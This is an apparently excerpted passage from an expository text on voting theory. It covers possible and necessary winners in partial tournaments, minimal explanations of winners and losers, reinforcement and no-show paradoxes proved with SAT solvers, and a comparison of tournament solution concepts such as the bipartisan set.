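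Suppose a beats b and b beats c, but nobody knows whether a beats c. Option a is the only possible Condorcet winner, but not a necessary one, because it might not beat c. All three options might be in the top cycle, but only a is certain to be there. A group that needs only one member of the top cycle can therefore choose a without holding the vote between a and c.

Checking every way of completing a large tournament would take too long, since 20 missing results allow more than a million completions. For many rules, checking a few extreme cases is enough. To test whether x could be uncovered, the case to check is one where x wins all its undecided contests, and the options x then beats win their undecided contests against those that still beat x. If x can reach every other option in at most two steps in this case, it is a possible winner, and otherwise it is not.

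| Rule | Is x a possible winner? | Is x a necessary winner? | Could exactly this set win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner, Copeland, top cycle | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Uncovered set | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Borda, minimax | Fast | Fast | Fast unless the number of voters is enormous |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | Equally hard | NP-complete |

In the last two rows, some individual votes in the pairwise contests are missing. Ranked pairs is hard here even with a fixed order for considering equal majorities, although fixing that order makes the winner easy to find once all the votes are known.

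Incomplete ballots are a harder problem than incomplete tournaments. Suppose Ines is the only voter, and we know that she prefers a to b but not where she ranks c. Then b cannot win, whatever her full ranking, because she ranks a above it. If we treated the two missing results separately, we would allow b to beat c and c to beat a, which would put b in the top cycle. Ines cannot hold both of those preferences while also preferring a to b.

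Filling in the tournament can therefore list too many possible winners and miss some necessary ones, but it is faster than working from incomplete ballots. According to Aziz and colleagues, finding the possible winners under Copeland's rule, the top cycle, Borda and minimax is computationally hard from incomplete ballots but easy from partial tournaments. Filling in the tournament can still rule options out, because an option that cannot win in any completed tournament cannot win with any completed ballots either.

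### The smallest set of results that settles the matter

Necessary winners can also help explain a known result. In *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025) look for the fewest comparisons that guarantee an option's place among the winners, whatever the other results. In the five-option example, four of the ten results are enough to show that a is uncovered: a beats b, c and e, and b beats d, so a reaches every other option in at most two steps.

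Guaranteeing an option a place in the top cycle or the uncovered set always takes exactly m − 1 comparisons for m options, one for each option it must reach. Copeland's rule can require many more, although the same four results are enough for a, since they give it three wins and every other option at least one loss. If five options each win two contests, guaranteeing any one of them a place under Copeland's rule takes eight of the ten results.

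For rules that use the sizes of majorities, the information needed to prove a winner is counted in individual votes in pairwise contests. In Condorcet's sixty-voter cycle, minimax chooses b, and 93 of the 180 votes are enough to prove it: 27 for b over a, 33 for b over c, and 33 for c over a. These guarantee b at least 27 votes in each of its contests, while a can get at most 27 against c, and c at most 27 against b.

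Supporters of a losing option may want to know why it lost. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026) finds the fewest comparisons that guarantee that an option loses. In the five-option example, e cannot win under Copeland's rule if it loses to a, c and d. It can then have at most one win, but the five options average two wins each, so another option must have more. This explains e's loss with only three results and without identifying the winner.

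Four results are enough to show that a covers e: a beats b, c and e, and d beats e. Whatever the other results are, a beats everything that e might beat. Showing that an option is outside the top cycle requires a group that excludes it and whose members all beat every option outside the group. This can take many more comparisons, up to about n²/4 for n options.

Sometimes an option is certain to lose before anyone knows which rival will finish ahead of it. Suppose a team can reach at most ten wins, while two rivals already have ten each and must still play each other, so one of them will finish with at least eleven. B. L. Schwartz turned this reasoning into a general test in 1966, and Contet and colleagues restate it for Borda's method. An option is certain to lose exactly when some group of rivals is sure to have an average score above the highest score the option can still reach.

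These explanations are much easier to check than to discover. Someone who already knows all the results can prove that an option is uncovered by pointing to m − 1 of them, which is 99 of the 4,950 results when there are 100 options. Finding such a proof without knowing any results in advance may require a number of comparisons that grows with the square of m.

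## Why has no single solution concept prevailed?

There are many solution concepts mainly because a Condorcet winner is the best option by several standards at once, and when there is no Condorcet winner, different options are best by different standards. No concept has replaced the others because reasonable requirements for a voting rule conflict, and people disagree about which to give up.

### One winner, many descriptions

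Suppose a tournament with m options has a Condorcet winner, w. Then all of these statements are true:

- Option w has the most wins. It beats all m − 1 others, and each of them loses at least once.
- Option w is the only uncovered one, because it beats every other option and everything that option beats.
- Option w comes first in every ranking that reverses as few results as possible. If a ranking put w lower, moving it to the top would restore at least one result and reverse no others.
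- In the two-player game, w is the sure choice in equilibrium. A lottery that gives w a probability p below 1 loses to w by 1 − p on average.

When there is no Condorcet winner, these four descriptions lead to Copeland's rule, the uncovered set, Slater's rule and the bipartisan set. Seedig gives a six-option tournament in which such concepts differ. Option f loses to all the others. Among the rest, a beats b and c; b beats c, d and e; c beats d and e; d beats a and e; and e beats a.

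| What is true of a Condorcet winner | Concept | Five-option example | Six-option tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the most wins | Copeland | a | b |
| It tops every ranking that reverses the fewest results | Slater | a | a, b |
| It is the sure choice in the two-player game | Bipartisan set | a, b, d | a, b, d |
| No option covers it | Uncovered set | a, b, c, d | a, b, d |
| Chains of wins lead from it to every other option | Top cycle | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d, e |

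In the six-option tournament, Slater's rule chooses both a and b. Reversing d's and e's wins over a puts a on top, while reversing a's wins over b and c puts b on top. Copeland's rule chooses only b. In the four-option example, Slater's rule chooses one option and Copeland's chooses two, so neither rule is simply a stricter version of the other.

Even a single description of a Condorcet winner can lead to several concepts, depending on how far a group relaxes it. A Condorcet winner reaches every other option in one step, where a step goes from an option to one it beats by majority. Allowing up to two steps gives the uncovered set, and allowing any number gives the top cycle. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) also studies the sets in between, which allow up to three steps, four steps and so on.

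Another way to relax the idea of a Condorcet winner is to look for one within subsets of the alternatives. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt and colleagues, notes that the uncovered set consists of the winners of all subsets that have a Condorcet winner and are not part of a larger subset that has one. The Banks set is defined in the same way, except that only subsets without majority cycles are considered.

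Several rules that use margins also extend a property of the Condorcet winner. Minimax starts from the fact that a Condorcet winner is the only option without a defeat, and Dodgson's rule from the fact that it is the only option that needs no changes to the ballots to beat every other. Other rules fit this account less well. Black's rule selects the Condorcet winner by stipulation and uses Borda's points if there is none. The minimal covering set began as a repair to the uncovered set, and the tournament equilibrium set came from a theory of how majorities form and break up. Borda's own method does not fit at all, since it can reject a Condorcet winner.

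The account also risks being circular, because any Condorcet-consistent rule can be used to describe the Condorcet winner as "the option this rule would choose". It explains something only when the description has some appeal of its own, so it works best for the simpler concepts, while many later ones are attempts to correct their faults.

The appeal of a solution concept can also depend on the decision being made. A sports league has an obvious reason to count wins, but a committee choosing among three versions of one bill and a single rival bill does not. Aleskerov and Subochev accordingly hold that no solution is best for every decision problem.

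### When two electorates merge

Reinforcement, the form of population-consistency for rules that choose sets, requires that if two separate electorates have some winners in common, exactly those options win when the electorates vote together. The example of Condorcet's 81 voters showed that a Condorcet-consistent rule that treats all voters and all options alike cannot always meet this requirement.

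A shorter proof needs only three options and nine voters, and it does not assume equal treatment.

| Ranking | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| a-b-c | 2 | 0 |
| b-c-a | 2 | 0 |
| c-a-b | 2 | 1 |
| a-c-b | 0 | 2 |

The rule must choose at least one option for the first group. Suppose a is among its choices. In the second group a is the Condorcet winner, so the rule chooses a there too, and by reinforcement it must choose a for all nine voters together. But c beats both a and b by five votes to four among the nine, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose only c. If the rule chose b or c for the first group instead, the same argument works with the options renamed.

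At a lecture in June 2022, the economist Hervé Moulin asked how few voters such a proof needs. Brandt and colleagues found in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that the answer is eight. They used a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to make a large logical formula true or proves that there is none. They have a short proof for rules that treat all voters alike, but the proofs they extracted for other rules involve hundreds or thousands of profiles. With seven voters, a suitable rule exists, which picks among the minimax winners using a table of points that favours some options over others. If a rule must treat all voters and all options alike, the conflict already arises with five voters.

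Borda's method satisfies reinforcement because the points from two electorates add up. In 1975 Peyton Young proved that, among rules that treat voters and options alike and let a large enough group decide the outcome, only those that award points for places in the ranking satisfy it. A group therefore has to choose between reinforcement and always electing the Condorcet winner. Supporters of Condorcet can adapt Risse's reply about balanced triples and argue that the first group is not neutral between a and c, because four of its six voters prefer c.

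### When a voter gains by staying home

The no-show paradox occurs when a voter would get a better result by not voting. It can happen under Kemeny's rule. Suppose a beats b by 1 vote, c beats d by 3, d beats a by 3, a and b each beat c by 5, and b beats d by 7. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking a-b-c-d, which overrules only d's win over a, so a wins.

Now two more voters arrive, both with the ranking d-a-b-c. They raise d's margin over a to 5 and a's margin over b to 3, but cut c's margin over d to 1. The best ranking becomes b-d-a-c, which overrules margins of 3 and 1, so b wins. Both newcomers prefer a to b and would have done better to stay at home. (With just one of them voting, a and b tie, so whichever way the tie is broken, one of the two arrivals changes the winner from a to b.)

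Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule that always picks a single winner suffers from the no-show paradox, in which a voter can get a better result by abstaining, if there are at least four options and 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the threshold to twelve voters and showed that with four options and fewer than twelve voters, some such rule avoids the paradox.

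Their proof starts with ten voters: two with the ranking a-b-d-c, two with d-c-a-b, three with b-d-c-a and three with c-a-b-d. Exchanging a with d and b with c leaves this profile unchanged, so we can assume the rule picks a or b. If it picks c or d, the same argument works with the names exchanged.

Suppose nobody ever gains by staying home. If two voters with the ranking a-b-c-d join, the winner among the twelve must still be a or b, because otherwise one of the two newcomers would have done better to stay home. The rest of the proof relies on two similar facts: a winning option must still win after a voter who ranks it first joins, and after a voter who ranks it last leaves.

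If a wins among the twelve voters, the first row of the table gives a contradiction, so b must win. Now one voter with the ranking d-c-a-b leaves. Voters must not gain by leaving, and this one ranks b last, so b still wins. Then two voters with the ranking c-a-b-d leave. By the same rule, the winner among the remaining nine must be b or d, but the last two rows rule out both.

| Supposed winner | Who leaves | Who joins | Must still win | Actual Condorcet winner |
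|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, among twelve | two b-d-c-a | one a-c-d-b | a | c |
| b, among nine | nobody | two b-a-d-c | b | a |
| d, among nine | one a-b-c-d | three d-c-b-a | d | b |

A computer found this argument without checking every profile. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, so even seven voters can produce more than four billion profiles if we keep track of who holds which ranking. Brandt, Geist and Peters first considered only rules that depend on margins, which leaves far fewer cases. For 15 voters, the formula still had 50 million variables and two billion conditions, and the solver took 50 minutes to process it.

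They then extracted a small set of conditions that contradict one another. The resulting proof for twelve voters used only ten of the 24 rankings, and all its profiles contained the same four voters. Limiting a new search to profiles of this kind let them drop the assumption about margins and find a proof that covers every rule.

For up to eleven voters, the solver instead produced a rule that avoids the paradox. The rule is a table with an entry for each of the 1,204,215 possible sets of margins, so a small committee with four options could avoid the paradox by looking up the winner in the table. The two familiar rules produce the paradox with fewer voters, Kemeny's rule with four and minimax with seven, however the group breaks ties.

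If a rule may choose a set of options, the problem arises only with slightly more voters. The limit rises from 12 voters to 17 if voters judge a set by its best member, and to 14 if they judge it by its worst. Using lotteries leaves the limit at 12 if voting must never make anyone worse off, however strongly they prefer one option to another.

With three options, minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order avoids the paradox for any number of voters. Brandt and colleagues proved that any other Condorcet-consistent rule that avoids it must choose among the minimax winners, provided that doubling the electorate never changes the rule's choice. This is a good argument for minimax when there are three options, but it does not extend to four.

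Neither paradox helps much in choosing between Condorcet-consistent rules, since all of them fail both tests in large enough electorates. They matter more when comparing these rules with Borda's method, which passes both. An extra ballot gives more points to the options it ranks higher, so it can't replace the winner with an option the new voter likes less.

### How the concepts compare

Other properties do separate the concepts. The table below covers those that use only the majority relation, with results mostly from *Tournament Solutions*.

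A rule is monotonic if a chosen option is still chosen after it turns a defeat into a win. A rule is stable if it chooses the same set from two lists exactly when it chooses that set from the two lists combined. Removing options that a stable rule rejects therefore never changes its choice. Copeland's rule is not stable. In the four-option example, it chooses a and b, but it chooses only a if c and d are removed.

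*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) motivates consistency conditions on choice with a diner who prefers apple pie to brownies but switches to brownies on hearing that chocolate mousse is also available, which seems irrational. Theorists have long imposed conditions on each chosen option separately, but these lead back to impossibility results like Arrow's. Stability is a weaker condition that applies to the chosen set as a whole, and several Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy it.

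The column on similar options shows whether a rule is composition-consistent, meaning it chooses the best groups of similar options and then the best options within them. "Partly" means results within a group don't affect which outside options win or whether the group has a winner. "Fast" means a computer can quickly test whether an option belongs to the chosen set, and "hard" means no fast method is known.

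The last column shows whether a rule resists strategic voting by Jerry Kelly's definition. A voter gains by misreporting a ranking only if the chosen set changes and the voter likes every option in the new set at least as much as every option in the old one. This definition suits voters who know nothing about how the group will pick one option from the set.

| Concept | Monotonic | Stable | Similar options | Computation | Resists strategic voting |
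|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Yes | No | No | Fast | No |
| Slater | Yes | No | Partly | Hard | No |
| Markov set | Yes | No | No | Fast | No |
| Top cycle | Yes | Yes | Partly | Fast | Yes |
| Uncovered set | Yes | No | Yes | Fast | Yes |
| Banks set | Yes | No | Yes | Hard | Not settled there |
| Minimal covering set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast | Yes |
| Tournament equilibrium set | No | No | Yes | Hard | No |
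| Bipartisan set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast | Yes |

(The tournament equilibrium set fails the first two tests only because of the rare counterexamples to Schwartz's conjecture.)

The five-option example shows how strategic voting works. Ines ranks the options a-b-c-d-e, Jon d-a-e-b-c and Kay c-e-b-d-a. Copeland's rule, Slater's rule and the Markov set all choose a, which Kay likes least. If she reports d-c-e-b-a instead, then d, which she prefers to a, beats every other option and wins.

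Under the bipartisan set, honest rankings produce a, b and d, and Kay's false ranking would again produce d alone. Kelly's definition does not count this as a gain, because Kay prefers b to d and might have got b by ranking honestly. The bipartisan set therefore discourages her from lying if she cannot guess how the group will choose among the three, but if she knows it will choose a, she has the same reason to lie as before.

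Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, showed that a rule resists strategic voting in Kelly's sense if moving an unchosen option down in voters' rankings never changes the choice. Rules that are both monotonic and stable have this property. But a Condorcet-consistent rule that uses only the majority relation fails Kelly's test if it ever picks a single option when there is no Condorcet winner, so a group cannot get both a definite answer and protection from strategic voting from such a rule.

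A stricter test assumes that someone with an unknown ranking, such as the chair, will pick from the chosen set. Voters can then compare more sets, so they have more ways to gain. Of the concepts in the table, only the top cycle is known to pass. Brandt and Lederer proved that, under mild conditions, it is the only rule based on margins that passes while allowing any option to win outright. The top cycle can, however, include an option that every voter ranks below the same other option. Felix Brandt and Christian Geist proved with computer help that no rule based only on the majority relation can both pass this test and exclude all such options.

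### The case for the bipartisan set

The bipartisan set and the minimal covering set have the best records in the table, and the first always lies inside the second. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) strengthened the case for the bipartisan set by showing that no stable rule is more selective on average.

This follows from pairing each tournament with the one produced by reversing every result that involves a given option x. The bipartisan set contains x in exactly one tournament of each pair. In the five-option example it contains a, but reversing all of a's results changes it to b, c and e. The bipartisan set therefore contains x in exactly half of all tournaments of a given size. The same is true of every option, so it chooses half the options on average. A stable rule must choose x in at least one tournament of each pair, so it can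 never choose fewer than half on average.

Brandt and colleagues also proved that the bipartisan set is the only rule this selective that is monotonic, stable and composition-consistent and chooses every option when all have the same number of wins. Seedig considers it the most desirable of these concepts, but several objections remain.

One drawback of the bipartisan set is that it doesn't select a single option unless there is a Condorcet winner. The set always has an odd number of members, so without a Condorcet winner it leaves at least three. Choosing the member with the highest probability in the lottery that defines the set would not be monotonic, because an option could stop being chosen after gaining a win. The group can instead draw from the lottery, if its members accept a decision by chance.

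The bipartisan set also does not depend on the size of each majority. In a three-option cycle it includes all three, even if one option loses by a single vote and the others lose by thousands. Many people would see those margins as a good reason to prefer the option that loses by one vote.

The argument also depends on how much stability matters. It appeals most to a group that expects its options to change and wants its choices to remain consistent. A committee that chooses once from a fixed list may care more about getting one answer. Brandt and Harrenstein acknowledge Amartya Sen's point that a change in the list can be a good reason to choose differently. For example, a modest guest may refuse the largest piece of cake but take that piece if a larger one is added. Brandt and colleagues concede that the condition about equal numbers of wins lacks the normative appeal of the others.

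Some solution concepts are hard to use in practice, too. A group of farsighted voters can reach the options in the top cycle or the Banks set through familiar parliamentary procedures. In 2013 Sean Horan proved that some series of two-way decisions does the same for the bipartisan set, but his proof does not specify the series. It may also be hard to explain to an option's supporters that it lost because it had probability zero in the equilibrium of a game.

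### How much depends on the choice?

Much of the disagreement disappears when there are three options and no ties. Minimax, Kemeny's rule, Dodgson's rule, Young's rule, ranked pairs, the Schulze rule and Split Cycle all make the same choice as Condorcet's remedy. In the Oakland school election, they would all have elected Hutchinson, who lost to Manigo by only 48 votes.

Condorcet-consistent rules can disagree when there is no Condorcet winner. In Oakland, each candidate's pairwise margins add up to 343 for Resnick, 208 for Hutchinson and −551 for Manigo, so Black's rule would have elected Resnick. The top cycle, the uncovered set and Copeland's rule would each have chosen all three candidates.

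Four options allow more disagreement, as the four-option example shows, but it may still be uncommon. The computer-made rule for up to eleven voters picks a minimax winner for 99.8 per cent of the possible sets of margins and a Kemeny winner for 98 per cent. At least one option must therefore win under both rules for about 97.8 per cent of them. (These figures count each set of margins once, whether or not real voters are likely to produce it.)

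With many options, the concepts can differ greatly in how many they choose. If a coin toss decides every contest in a large tournament, the uncovered set, the Banks set and the minimal covering set almost always contain every option, while the bipartisan set contains half of them on average.

One reason is that some solution concepts, such as the uncovered set, can fail to rule out any options. If y beats x, then y covers x unless some third option loses to x and beats y. When each majority contest is a coin flip, a given third option does this with probability 1/4. With 50 options, the chance that none of the other 48 does is (3/4)⁴⁸, or about one in a million. There are 1,225 pairs, so the chance that any option is covered is only about one in 800. Mark Fey and Alex Scott proved the corresponding results for the Banks set and the minimal covering set.

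The coin-toss model does not describe real voters. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) describes simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which voters, some with similar preferences, rank all the options. Most of the solution concepts were much more selective in these simulations than in the coin-toss model.

According to Seedig, the top cycle very rarely contains more than three options in real data. If it contains exactly three and there are no ties, every concept in the comparison table selects all three, so it makes no difference which of those concepts is used.
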